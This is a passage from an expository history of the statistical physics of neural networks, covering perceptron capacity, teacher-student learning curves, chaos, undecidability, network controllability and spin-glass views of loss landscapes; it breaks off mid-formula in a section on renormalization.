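We can picture a set of N weights as a point on a sphere, since only the direction of the weight vector matters. Each association rules out half of the sphere. Gardner used the replica method to calculate the typical volume that remains. Her order parameter q is the overlap between two weight vectors picked at random from the remaining region. It starts at 0 and rises towards 1 as the number of associations, P, approaches 2N and the region shrinks to a point. A network of 1,000 units could therefore hold 2,000 random patterns,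 compared with 138 under Hopfield's formula.

For the perceptron, this can be checked without replicas. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that the fraction of all possible labellings of P points that a perceptron can produce equals the probability of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This is exactly one half at P = 2N. For N = 1,000, it is about 99% at P = 1,900 and 1.5% at P = 2,100. The drop becomes sharper as N grows because the proportion of heads varies less over more tosses.

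At 2N the perceptron stores its associations with no safety margin. Gardner also calculated the capacity when each input must clear zero by at least κ, measured in units of the typical size of a random input:

P/N = 1 / [(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)]

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(κ) is the area under it to the left of κ. The formula gives a capacity of 2 when κ = 0 and 0.52 when κ = 1, so a margin equal to one typical input reduces the capacity by about three quarters.

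Restricting the weights to +1 and −1 reduces the capacity to about 0.83N. This case shows again why one must average the logarithm of the number of sets of weights that fit. There are 2^N possible sets, and each fits P random labels with probability 2^(−P), so the average number that fit is 2^(N−P). For N = 1,000 and P = 900, the average is 2^100. Yet according to the replica calculation, no set of weights fits for almost every draw of the labels, and the average comes from rare draws that enormous numbers of sets fit.

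### Learning a rule from a teacher

A perceptron that has memorised random labels can predict the label of a new input no better than chance. To study learning, physicists introduced a second network, the teacher, which labels the examples by a fixed rule. The first network, the student, is trained on these labelled examples to reproduce the rule. Its generalization error ε is the probability that it labels a new input differently from the teacher, and a learning curve shows how ε falls as the number of examples grows.

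In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby treated training as a noisy process at temperature T. In the long run, the probability of each set of weights is proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is its error on the training examples. At T = 0, this amounts to picking a set of weights at random from those that fit every example.

Suppose teacher and student are both perceptrons with weights of +1 or −1, and inputs point in every direction with equal probability. The error is then ε = arccos(R)/π, where R is the overlap between the two sets of weights. If 10% of the student's weights are wrong, R is 0.8 and the student mislabels 20% of new inputs.

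Haussler and colleagues set out the learning curve as a competition between two quantities. The number of students with a fraction p of wrong weights is about e^(N × H(p)), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Each of them fits all of αN examples with probability (1 − ε)^(αN), where α now stands for the number of examples per weight. The average number that survive is therefore about

e^(N × [H(p) + α ln(1 − ε)])

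When N = 1,000 and p = 0.15, H is 0.423 and ε is 0.253. With 1.4 examples per weight, the exponent is about 14, so on average more than a million such students remain. With 1.5 examples per weight, it is about −15, and almost certainly none remain. Above 1.448 examples per weight, the bracket is negative for every p greater than zero, so only the student identical to the teacher remains. The upper bound on the error then drops from about 25% straight to zero.

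The actual jump comes earlier, because the average number of survivors again includes rare draws. Replica calculations put the jump at 1.245 examples per weight. Haussler and colleagues noted that this figure was consistent with computer searches through every possible student for networks of up to 32 weights. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) credits Géza Györgyi with first demonstrating such a jump more rigorously within statistical physics. Gabrié and colleagues report that in 2018 Jean Barbier and others proved the replica results for perceptrons where the student is built with the correct model of how the teacher's weights and labels arise.

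The error falls smoothly when weights are continuous, and *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) explains the contrast with weights that can only be +1 or −1. With these binary weights, even the closest wrong student has one weight with the wrong sign. For N = 1,000, this student mislabels 2% of inputs, so its chance of fitting 1,245 examples is about one in 100 billion. Continuous weights allow students arbitrarily close to the teacher. The share of students with an error of at most ε shrinks roughly as ε^N, and a student with error ε has a chance of about e^(−αNε) of fitting αN examples. The product of these two quantities is largest at ε = 1/α, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves the error.

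Noise in training delays the jump. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* shows that when the noise is very strong, only the ratio α/T matters, where α is the number of examples per weight and T is the noise level. Its formula for binary weights puts the jump at a ratio of about 1.7, so training at T = 10 would need about 17 examples per weight to reach it.

These calculations become less reliable in the more realistic case where the student can't reproduce the teacher's rule exactly. Seung and colleagues found that in this case their simpler approximations generally gave the wrong shape for the learning curve. More noise in training sometimes reduced the generalization error. The students could also enter a true spin-glass phase, with many equally good solutions separated by high barriers.

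### Typical cases and worst cases

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded statistical learning theory, whose guarantees hold in the worst case. These guarantees depend on the VC dimension d of a class of students, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For a perceptron with N weights and no bias, d is N. If a student fits all of m examples, its error is, with high probability, at most about d/m, apart from logarithmic factors. This bound holds for any distribution of inputs and any rule in the class, and Haussler and colleagues point out that no equally general bound can be much tighter.

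This generality makes the bounds loose. For the perceptron with 1,000 binary weights, the simplest worst-case bound on the error after m examples is the logarithm of the number of students divided by m, or 693/m. The closest wrong student has an error of 2%, so the bound guarantees perfect learning only when it falls below 2%, which takes about 34,000 examples. In the typical case, 1,245 are enough. In general, for N weights, the number of examples the worst-case bounds require grows as N^(3/2), whereas the number actually needed grows as N.

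Haussler and colleagues give an even larger gap. Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 random bits, and each student answers "yes" only if certain bits are all on. If the correct rule is always to answer "yes", each example lets the student discard about half of its remaining conditions. About ten examples remove nearly all of them, while the worst-case bounds require on the order of 1,000. But if the rule is always to answer "no", the same class of students learns only gradually. A typical-case calculation therefore depends on the distribution of the inputs, and sometimes on the rule as well, and nobody can write these down for photographs or text.

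Typical-case theory fits some practical experience better than worst-case theory. Haussler and colleagues cite experiments on handwritten characters in which networks generalized well from fewer examples than they had weights, where worst-case bounds are uninformative. Huang and Deng make the same criticism of worst-case guarantees for today's much larger networks. But a typical-case result doesn't limit the error when an opponent chooses the inputs. A perceptron with 1% error is wrong on every input in the narrow wedge between its own boundary and the teacher's, and the opponent can take all the test inputs from that wedge.

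### Random data and shallow networks

Critics still object that these calculations assume random data and very simple networks. *The Shape of Learning Curves* notes that most theoretical results on abrupt learning concern simple learners such as the perceptron, usually with binary weights. Gabrié and colleagues conceded in 2023 that replica calculations seemed to fall short for deep networks in general. They also pointed out that the method describes the most numerous solutions, which efficient training algorithms don't find. Numerical evidence from simple networks suggests that these algorithms end up in unusual regions where many other solutions lie close together. A correct calculation of the typical solution may therefore describe networks that training never produces.

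For a long time, physicists could analyze only simplified networks with hidden layers, such as those with just a few hidden units, frozen inner weights or no nonlinear functions. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues analyzed networks without these simplifications in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025), which *Physical Review X* published in 2026.

Barbier and colleagues studied networks in which the width of each hidden layer is proportional to the number of inputs d, and the number of examples is αd², which is comparable to the number of weights. With 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, for instance, the hidden layer has 20,000 weights, and α = 3 means 120,000 examples. They chose this regime because a network must adapt to its task to do well in it. They add that language models also train on a number of tokens proportional to their number of weights, although they acknowledge that language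 models are far more intricate.

The teacher is a network with random weights and the same layers as the student. Its inputs are random, and its outputs contain a little noise. The student is given everything about this set-up except the teacher's weights. It predicts by averaging over all possible sets of weights, each counted according to its probability given the examples. This gives the best possible prediction, so the student's error is a lower limit for any training method that uses the same data.

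### The transitions in a multilayer network

The calculation combines the replica method with the theory of large random matrices. Its order parameters include the overlaps between the student's hidden units and the teacher's. With one hidden layer and few examples, these overlaps are zero, meaning the student matches none of the teacher's hidden units and learns at most a quadratic approximation to the teacher's function. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase, because the error doesn't depend on the distribution of the teacher's hidden weights, as long as its mean and variance stay the same.

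Above a critical value of α, individual hidden units in the student begin to align with units in the teacher, a change called specialisation. The units with the strongest influence on the output align first. If the output weights take two different sizes, there are two transitions, and if the weights are all equal, the units align together. With tanh, a common S-shaped function, there is no quadratic part to learn, so the error stays flat until the transition and then drops suddenly.

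With two hidden layers, the second can specialise only if the first does. In one case with output weights drawn from a bell curve, the second layer began to align at about α = 2.8, starting with its most influential units. For three or more hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues had to restrict the nonlinear function to keep the formulas manageable. Under this restriction, all the layers specialise at the same value of α, but the deeper ones match the teacher less closely. Learning a deeper teacher also takes more examples per layer.

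Barbier and colleagues compared these predictions with results from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that samples sets of weights according to their probability given the examples. In networks with one or two hidden layers and 200 inputs, the errors and overlaps agreed closely with the theory. For three hidden layers, they used 50 inputs or fewer for most of the comparison because the sampler got stuck in larger networks. They started these runs at the teacher's weights, so the agreement confirms what the best solutions look like but doesn't show that a student could find them.

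The theory also assumes, without proof, that the outputs of the teacher and of several sampled students on a new input jointly follow a bell curve. In a direct test, a measure of this joint distribution differed from the prediction by 1.5% on average. Barbier and colleagues believe the theory is exact in some cases. But in one special case, their equations appeared to predict specialisation where a rigorous result rules it out. The two answers for the average of ln Z differed by at most about 1%, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the discrepancy came from the theory or from numerical error.

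They partly answered the objection about random data by using real images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels. The theory needed only the correlations between pixels, and it predicted the error well except when there were few examples. But a random teacher network supplied the labels, so the test did not involve recognising the digits.

### Whether training reaches the best solution

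Students that started from random weights usually did much worse than the theoretical best. Barbier and colleagues trained them with the Monte Carlo method and with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent. With one hidden layer and equal output weights, the error under Adam fell quickly and then plateaued. The time to leave the plateau grew exponentially with the number of inputs. For output weights drawn from a bell curve, the tests were inconclusive.

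The theory predicts the error at the plateau, which corresponds to a second, worse solution of the same equations. With tanh units, Adam stopped close to the error of the universal phase. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, it stopped at twice that error. Giving the student five times as many hidden units as the teacher reduced the error to about 1.2 times the universal value, as if the student were averaging five separate solutions, but the student still never reached the specialised solution in a practical time.

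The outcome was harder to predict from the equations alone when the network had two hidden layers. At α = 4, the Monte Carlo method reached a state in which only the first layer had specialised, and the error matched the theory's value for that state. Adam remained at the worse, universal solution, and Barbier and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Their theory describes the possible end states of training but doesn't describe how training reaches them. Rudy Skerk, one of the five physicists, told Foffano in *How AI Learns* that they had studied the best performance possible "on a very specific task" and now plan to find out whether the training algorithms used in practice can reach it.

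## Known local rules without prediction or control, 1972 to 2015

The calculations for memories and perceptrons worked partly because physicists already knew which collective quantities to calculate. Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, had argued that knowing the laws of the parts isn't enough to provide this knowledge. He accepted that everything obeys a few simple laws but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them. New kinds of behaviour appear at each larger scale, and he thought understanding them takes research as fundamental as the search for the laws.

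One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom on one side of three hydrogen atoms. The laws of quantum mechanics favour neither side, and the nitrogen flips from one to the other about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has seen the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride flip, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never reverses its handedness. The same laws apply to ammonia and sugar, but the sugar molecule lacks the symmetry of those laws. Physicists call this broken symmetry, and the magnet that settles at a magnetization of either 0.71 or −0.71 is another example.

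Anderson also pointed to superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance. Physicists had all the laws they needed 30 years before they explained it. This example shows that reconstruction is hard, but not that it is impossible. Physicists also knew what they were trying to explain, because superconductors already existed in laboratories. Anderson's argument therefore counts more against predicting new behaviour than against explaining it afterwards.

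### Systems with no shortcut

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, gave a more exact reason why known rules might not be enough. He used cellular automata, the simplest of which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. All cells update together at each step, and each cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible arrangements, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules.

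Some automata are easy to predict. If a pattern repeats every 7 steps, its state at step one billion is the same as at step 6, because one billion leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Wolfram argued that an automaton that can imitate any computer can have no general shortcut of this kind, because a computer could then work out the result of any program, including its own, faster than by running it. He called this lack of a shortcut computational irreducibility.

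Researchers already knew of automata that could imitate any computer, but Wolfram made the larger claim that irreducibility is common in nature. He supported it mainly by noting that scientists study many systems only by simulation and know few shortcuts for them, though the lack of a known shortcut does not prove that none exists. He conceded that the known ways of building a computer out of physical parts such as colliding spheres are arcane.

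In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that physicists rarely want to know the value of every cell. They looked for coarse-grained versions of the 256 rules, in which a single cell replaces a block of cells and some detail is lost.

Their clearest success was rule 146. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. The resulting patterns look random, but three adjacent 1s can only come from five adjacent 1s in the step before. If we divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block full when it contains only 1s, a block is full after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were full at the start. The full blocks thus follow a much simpler rule, number 128, whose results can be calculated without simulation. An unbroken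 stretch of 1s loses one cell at each end per step, so a stretch of 1,001 cells will be 201 cells long after 400 steps. The simple rule gives no information about the irregular patterns on either side of the stretch.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. Not all of these make prediction easier, because some are as complicated as the original rules. For rule 110, which can imitate any computer, the only simple coarse version they found tracks whether the block 01010 occurs. The rule never produces that block, so the prediction that it won't appear after the start is correct but nearly useless. They found no coarse version for the other sixteen rules, including the random-looking rule 30, and didn't know whether this was only because they lacked computing power.

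An irreducible system can therefore have predictable large-scale features, but finding them was the difficulty Anderson described. Physicists already know such features for a gas, even though each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, as *Prediction* (2010) points out.

### Chaos in random networks

Neural networks can be chaotic too. Hopfield's proof that his network settles needed symmetric weights. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in Random Neural Networks*, studied large networks in which the weights in the two directions between a pair of units are independent random numbers. If hᵢ is the total input that unit i has accumulated, it changes according to

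dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(g hⱼ)

The first term makes the input fade unless other units renew it. The weights Jᵢⱼ have mean 0 and variance 1/N, and g sets the coupling strength.

The critical value is g = 1. When activity is weak, tanh(gh) is close to gh, and the equation becomes linear. Each pattern of activity then grows or fades at the rate gλ − 1, where λ is the real part of an eigenvalue of the weight matrix. For a large random matrix of this kind, the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius 1, so the largest growth rate is g − 1. Below g = 1, all activity dies away. Above it, some patterns grow until the tanh curve flattens and stops their growth, and the activity then fluctuates irregularly without settling.

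The distance between two nearly identical states of the network grows as e^(Λt), where Λ is the Lyapunov exponent and t is measured in response times of a single unit. Just above the transition, Λ is about (g − 1)²/2, which is roughly 0.005 at g = 1.1. At that rate, a tiny difference takes about 1,400 response times to grow a thousandfold. Measuring the starting state twice as accurately extends the forecast by only about 140 response times.

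The averages can still be calculated. Each unit receives a sum of many small random contributions, which acts on it like noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The strength and timing of this noise depend on the average activity of the units, and each unit's activity depends on the noise. Requiring the noise and the activity to be consistent gives a mean-field theory like the one for the magnet, except that the unknown is a function of time. This function is the autocorrelation, which measures how closely a unit's activity at one moment resembles its activity some time later. The theory is exact as N goes to infinity. Just above the transition, it puts the mean square of h close to g − 1, or about 0.1 for g = 1.1. *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks* (Crisanti and Sompolinsky, 2018) adds that in large networks only the mean and variance of the weights normally matter, which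 is a form of universality.

Whether the transition is abrupt or gradual depends on the units' response curve. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) shows that chaos can appear abruptly, with Λ already well above zero, if the curve is least steep at zero input. The tanh curve is steepest there, so its transition is gradual. According to *Optimal Sequence Memory in Driven Random Networks* (2018), a time-varying external input suppresses chaos and moves the transition to considerably stronger coupling. An input can therefore stabilize a network whose activity would otherwise be unpredictable beyond a short time. All these calculations assume random weights, and theorists later applied similar ones to the layers of deep networks before training.

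### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, showed a stronger limit on prediction than chaos by constructing magnets in which even the average can't be calculated. They relied on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Such problems, which no single algorithm can solve in every case, are called undecidable, though individual cases may still be easy.

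Gu and colleagues built an infinite Ising lattice from repeating blocks of spins. They chose the couplings so that, at the lowest energy, the spins along one edge of a block give the result of a logical operation on the spins along the opposite edge. They connected the blocks so that successive rows of the lattice reproduce successive steps of a cellular automaton. A magnetic field fixes the first row, which sets the automaton's starting state. If the automaton can simulate any computer, the lowest-energy arrangement of the spins contains the entire history of a program.

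To make the program affect the magnetization, they added "magnifier" blocks, whose spins are nearly all 1 or nearly all 0 depending on a single input. Large enough magnifiers dominate the average over the lattice, so the proportion of the automaton's cells that are 1 over its whole history can be read from the magnetization. For suitable automata, that proportion depends on what the program does. An algorithm that could calculate the magnetization of every such lattice would therefore answer questions that Turing proved no algorithm can answer. Gu and colleagues' proof applies to magnets at their lowest energy, or zero temperature. They expected it to extend to higher temperatures but didn't prove this.

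In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) obtained a similar result for the spectral gap, a central quantity in quantum physics. The gap is the difference between a system's lowest energy and its next lowest. In a gapless system, the possible energies form a continuous range just above the lowest one as the system becomes infinitely large. For every whole number n, Cubitt and colleagues specified how neighbouring spins on a square grid interact. The resulting system has a gap of at least 1 if a fixed universal computer halts on input n, and is gapless if the computer never halts.

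In their construction, the interactions force the spins into a pattern of squares of ever larger sizes. The lowest-energy state records a run of the computer along one edge of every square, and a larger square has room for a longer run. Each run that halts adds a little energy. If the computer halts, it does so in every square above a certain size, and the number of these squares grows with the area of the grid, so the total added energy does too. Further interactions turn this energy difference into the presence or absence of a gap.

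The result shows that extrapolating from small systems to large ones can fail. Some of these systems look gapless at every size up to a threshold, where a gap suddenly opens. The threshold can be arbitrarily large, and no general algorithm can calculate it.

Cubitt and colleagues acknowledged that their systems were highly artificial and that small changes to the interactions might destroy the effect. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, studied a later version on a one-dimensional chain. They proved that adding an arbitrarily small energy to one of the states a site can take makes the question decidable, because the construction depends on energies that cancel exactly. They don't know whether the same is true on the grid, where the pattern of squares is more rigid. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral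 gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, showed that the undecidability doesn't depend on the edges of the finite systems used to define the gap. For an infinite chain with no edges, they found an algorithm that gives ever tighter upper limits on the gap, but proved that no algorithm can always decide whether the gap is greater than zero.

These proofs concern infinite families of specially built, infinitely large systems, so none of them shows that the behaviour of a real neural network is undecidable. A real network has a finite number of units, and a computer stores their states to finite precision, so we can always find out what the network does by running it. Wolfram made the same point about finite automata. An automaton with 100 cells that each hold 0 or 1 must repeat an earlier state within 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so its fate is decidable, though working it out could take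 about 10³⁰ steps. Gu and colleagues answered that scientists understand large finite systems through concepts such as phase transitions, which apply strictly only to infinite systems. This is a fair point about understanding, but the behaviour of a finite system can still be calculated in principle.

The more serious problem for finite systems is the amount of computing required. Running a language model on one prompt takes a limited amount of computing. But with 50,000 possible tokens, checking every 20-token prompt to be certain that none produces a particular answer would take about 10⁹⁴ runs. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) links the undecidable properties of infinite lattices to NP-complete properties of finite ones. No known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem in a practical amount of time. Typical cases may be much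 easier, so this difficulty limits guarantees about rare behaviours more than predictions of averages.

### How many inputs control a network

Controlling a system is a separate problem, and engineers have an exact test for one class of systems. In the early 1960s Rudolf Kalman studied linear systems, whose states change according to

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the states of the N units, the matrix A contains the weights between them, u lists the outside inputs, and B specifies which units receive them. The system is controllable if some choice of inputs over time can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Kalman showed that this is possible exactly when the matrix

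[B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B]

has rank N, meaning that its columns point in N independent directions. The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push the system directly. Those of AB are the directions in which they push it through one link, those of A²B through two links, and so on. Paths of N or more links add no new directions.

In a chain of four units, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, the input enters at unit 1 and the links have weights a, b and c. The four columns are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, a, 0, 0), (0, 0, ab, 0) and (0, 0, 0, abc). If no weight is zero, the columns are independent and one input controls the whole chain.

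Now let unit 1 be a hub with links to three leaves, which have no outgoing links. An input to the hub gives the columns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, a, b, c), followed by two columns of zeros, so the rank is only 2. The input can move the leaves only in the proportions a : b : c, so it can't raise one while keeping the other two still.

Kalman's test requires the weights, which scientists often don't know. In 1974 Ching-Tai Lin introduced structural controllability, which depends only on which links exist and holds for almost all values of their weights. Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási used it in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011) to count the driver nodes, the units that need an independent input. A matching is a set of links in which no two start at the same unit and no two end at the same unit. If the largest possible matching has M links, the smallest number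 of driver nodes is

max(1, N − M)

All three links of the chain can belong to one matching, so the chain needs 4 − 3 = 1 driver. In the other network, every link starts at the hub, so a matching can contain only one of them, and the network needs 4 − 1 = 3 drivers. The hub and two of the leaves can be the drivers, with the hub controlling the remaining leaf.

Computers can find the largest matching quickly even in very large networks. Liu, Slotine and Barabási found that the number of drivers depends mainly on how many links each unit has. Sparse networks with a few highly connected hubs need the most drivers, and the drivers tend not to be the hubs. Under the theorem, controlling networks of genes that regulate one another requires inputs to about 80% of the genes.

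### Objections to counting driver nodes

In 2011, Franz-Josef Müller and Andreas Schuppert objected to the figure of 80% because biologists can turn a skin cell into a stem cell by adding only four factors. The theorem counts the inputs needed to reach every conceivable state, most of which cells never enter and researchers don't want to produce. Moving a cell between two of its natural stable states is much easier, because the cell's own dynamics produce most of the change. The same applies to keeping a system's behaviour within chosen limits.

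Noah Cowan and colleagues objected in 2012 that the count ignores how each unit behaves on its own. Real units usually return to rest at some rate, which acts as a link from the unit to itself. If every unit has such a self-loop, these loops form a matching of N links, and the formula always gives one driver. In the hub network, a single input to the hub is enough if the three leaves decay at different rates. The input can first push all the leaves up and then, because they fall at different speeds, bring each to its own target. If they all decay at the same rate, the network still needs three drivers. In other networks, one independent input may have to reach several units directly, but the number of links per unit no longer determines how many inputs are necessary.

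That single input may need to be extremely strong. Suppose two leaves receive the same signal from the hub and decay at rates of 1 and 1.01. To make their values differ by 1 within one unit of time, starting from rest, the input has to drive both above 100 along the way. Weak links also require strong inputs. If each weight in the four-unit chain is 0.1 instead of 1, moving only the last unit to a given value takes an input 1,000 times as large. The usual measure of control energy, the square of the input added up over time, is then a million times as large. Jie Sun and Adilson Motter showed in 2013 that numerical attempts to compute such inputs often fail, even for networks that clearly pass Kalman's test.

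The theory is also linear, whereas neurons saturate. Suppose the units in the weak chain fade at rate 1 and pass on tanh(x) instead of x. Unit 1 can then send a signal of at most 1, however strong its input, so unit 2 can't rise above 0.1, unit 3 above about 0.01, or unit 4 above about 0.001. For a nonlinear network, passing Kalman's test near a resting state guarantees control only near that state.

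All these objections came up in a dispute about the brain. In 2015 Shi Gu, Danielle Bassett and others applied a linear model to maps of the connections between brain regions. They reported that an input to a single region could in theory control the whole network, but would take too much energy to be practical, and that different regions were suited to different kinds of change. Chengyi Tu, Samir Suweis and colleagues replied in 2018 that control from one region failed in numerical tests, and that random networks gave much the same results as the brain maps. Bassett and two of her co-authors answered that controllability in theory doesn't depend on whether a computer can calculate the input accurately. That answer supports the mathematical claim, but a doctor who wants to change activity in a patient's brain needs an input weak enough to be safe and a model that stays accurate once the neurons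 respond.

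## Four physical analogies for deep networks, from 2014

By 2014, deep networks recognised speech and images better than other methods, but nobody could explain why gradient descent trained them so reliably. Physicists looked for systems they had already solved that might behave similarly. They compared the loss to the energy of a spin glass, the layers to steps of renormalization, and how signals pass through layers to the activity of random recurrent networks. They also used the physics of diffusion to develop a method for generating images.

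### The loss as the energy of a spin glass

A deep network's loss is a function of all its weights, and we can picture it as a landscape with many valleys. Training the small networks of the 1980s and 1990s often ended in valleys where the loss was still high. Larger networks seemed not to have this problem, and training them from different random weights led to similar losses.

In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues proposed an explanation based on networks of ReLU units. The output of such a network is a sum over paths, each running from one input through one unit in every hidden layer to the output. A path contributes its input times the weights along it if all its units are on, meaning that their total inputs are positive. Otherwise it contributes nothing. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and one output has 100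 × 50 × 50 = 250,000 paths, with three weights on each.

This resembles the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model whose "spins" can take any value as long as the sum of their squares is fixed. With three spins in each interaction, its energy is, up to a constant factor,

E = Σ Xᵢⱼₖ wᵢ wⱼ wₖ (summed over all i, j and k)

where each coupling Xᵢⱼₖ is an independent random number. To get from the network to this formula, Choromanska and colleagues had to assume that every path has its own independent random input, although in the example 2,500 paths share each input. They also assumed that every path is on with the same probability, whatever the input. Further assumptions fixed the sum of the squared weights and let a smaller set of weights, spread evenly over the network, stand in for the full set. They called some of this "possibly unrealistic".

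Mathematicians had already calculated how low the minima of this spin glass lie. At a minimum, the surface curves upwards in every direction. With thousands of directions, this almost never happens far above the bottom, where nearly every flat point is a saddle, which curves downwards in at least one direction. For three-spin interactions and a large number Λ of weights, the minima lie between about −1.657Λ and −1.633Λ, so the highest is within 1.5% of the lowest. Finding the lowest would take exponentially long, but Choromanska and colleagues thought this didn't matter, because the lowest training loss often comes from overfitting, in which the network fits accidents of its training examples.

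They tested the idea on handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, by training networks with one hidden layer from many random starting points. The losses on new images varied less from run to run as the hidden layer grew from 25 to 500 units. The correlation between the training loss and the loss on new images also fell, from 0.76 to 0.41, so a slightly better minimum mattered less in a larger network.

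Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, pointed out that the spin-glass formula no longer contains the correct answers for the training examples or the ReLU function. The predicted landscape is therefore the same whether the network is learning to recognise digits or to reproduce random labels. Kawaguchi dropped most of the assumptions and proved that deep networks without nonlinear functions have no poor local minima with squared-error loss. But the extension to ReLU networks still assumed that paths switch on and off independently of the input, which in effect averages out the nonlinearity. Huang and Deng add that the result doesn't cover cross-entropy, the loss used for language models, and that networks with more than one hidden layer can have very flat saddles that gradient descent escapes slowly.

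*Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) proved, under much weaker assumptions, that nonlinear networks can have bad local minima. This doesn't mean that training usually ends in one. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues extended the spin-glass calculation beyond ReLU units, but they too described the assumptions behind the original mapping as very strong.

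### Does training behave like a glass?

A more direct test is to compare how the two systems change over time. After a spin glass cools suddenly, it rearranges itself more and more slowly, which physicists call ageing. To measure this, they wait for some time after the cooling, record the state, and see how long the spins take to move a given distance from it. The spins take longer if the physicists waited longer before recording the state.

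Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, made this measurement on the weights of four networks during training. The smallest network had about 60,000 weights and the largest, by the team's count, had 300 million. Two of the co-authors, Gérard Ben Arous and Yann LeCun, had also worked on the 2014 mapping. While the loss was falling, the networks aged much as a three-spin glass does. But the glass then stays well above its lowest energy and keeps ageing, whereas the networks reached a loss close to zero and stopped ageing, with their weights drifting at random near the bottom of the landscape.

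One of the four networks had a single, very wide hidden layer. Earlier theory suggested that this design has no barriers between valleys. The network still slowed down like the others, so the slowing probably comes from a growing number of nearly flat directions. When Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut its hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10, the loss no longer reached zero and the movement of the weights did look glassy. They conjectured that a phase transition separates networks with too few weights to fit their data from networks with more than enough.

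Glasses made of particles, such as window glass, are also an imperfect match. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, trained about 10,000 networks, mainly on 60,000 images of digits, and added controlled noise to mimic temperature. The networks could reach a loss near zero once they had about 0.18 weights per image, or roughly 11,000 weights. At low temperatures, networks aged if they were below this threshold or were trained with a penalty on large weights, but not otherwise. None of the networks showed the dramatic increase in relaxation time that defines a glass, or "caging", in which neighbours temporarily trap a particle. These networks were small by current standards, but the results agree with the earlier ones on the effect of size.

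The valleys also turned out to be less separate than the spin-glass picture suggests. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, took pairs of image-recognition networks trained from different random weights. The loss rises steeply on a straight line between the trained weights of two such networks. They placed a chain of points along this line and moved each point downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, a method that chemists use to find the easiest route for a reaction. The chain bent into a path along which the loss stayed almost constant. The networks at the two ends were still distinct, since each misclassified at most 70% of the images that the other did. Huang and Deng cite a later proof that, in sufficiently large networks of a certain kind, all the weights with a loss below any given level form one connected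 region.

Choromanska and colleagues were right that large networks reach similarly good solutions from different starting points, but the spin glass analogy doesn't correctly explain why. Large networks have so many spare weights that they can reach the bottom of the loss surface, where the solutions are connected, instead of stopping in a narrow band of separate valleys.

Later spin-glass research has been more useful because it looked at unusual solutions. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) reviews this work for the perceptron with weights of +1 and −1. Most sets of weights that fit the data are isolated, and algorithms that aim for them take exponentially long. But when physicists give more weight to solutions with many others nearby, the replica method reveals rare, dense clusters. In a perceptron with N weights, these clusters appear to stay connected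 up to about 0.77N random patterns. Physicists conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find solutions between that point and the perceptron's capacity of 0.83N patterns. Solutions in the clusters also do better on new examples. In 2016, Pratik Chaudhari and others, including Choromanska, LeCun and Riccardo Zecchina, used the idea to design Entropy-SGD, a form of gradient descent that favors wide valleys. According to the review, algorithms inspired by this picture are now widely used, though the review's evidence comes from much simpler networks than those used in practice.

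### Layers as renormalization steps

In a network that recognises images, early layers tend to respond to edges and later ones to larger shapes. This looks like renormalization, where each step replaces a group of spins with a coarser one. Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab argued in 2014 that for one type of network the two procedures are the same.

They used a version of renormalization that Leo Kadanoff had developed in the 1970s. It starts from a magnet with fine spins v and energy H(v), and adds coarse spins h through a coupling function T(v, h). Summing over the fine spins gives the energy H′ of the coarser magnet:

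e^(−H′(h)) = Σᵥ e^(T(v, h) − H(v))

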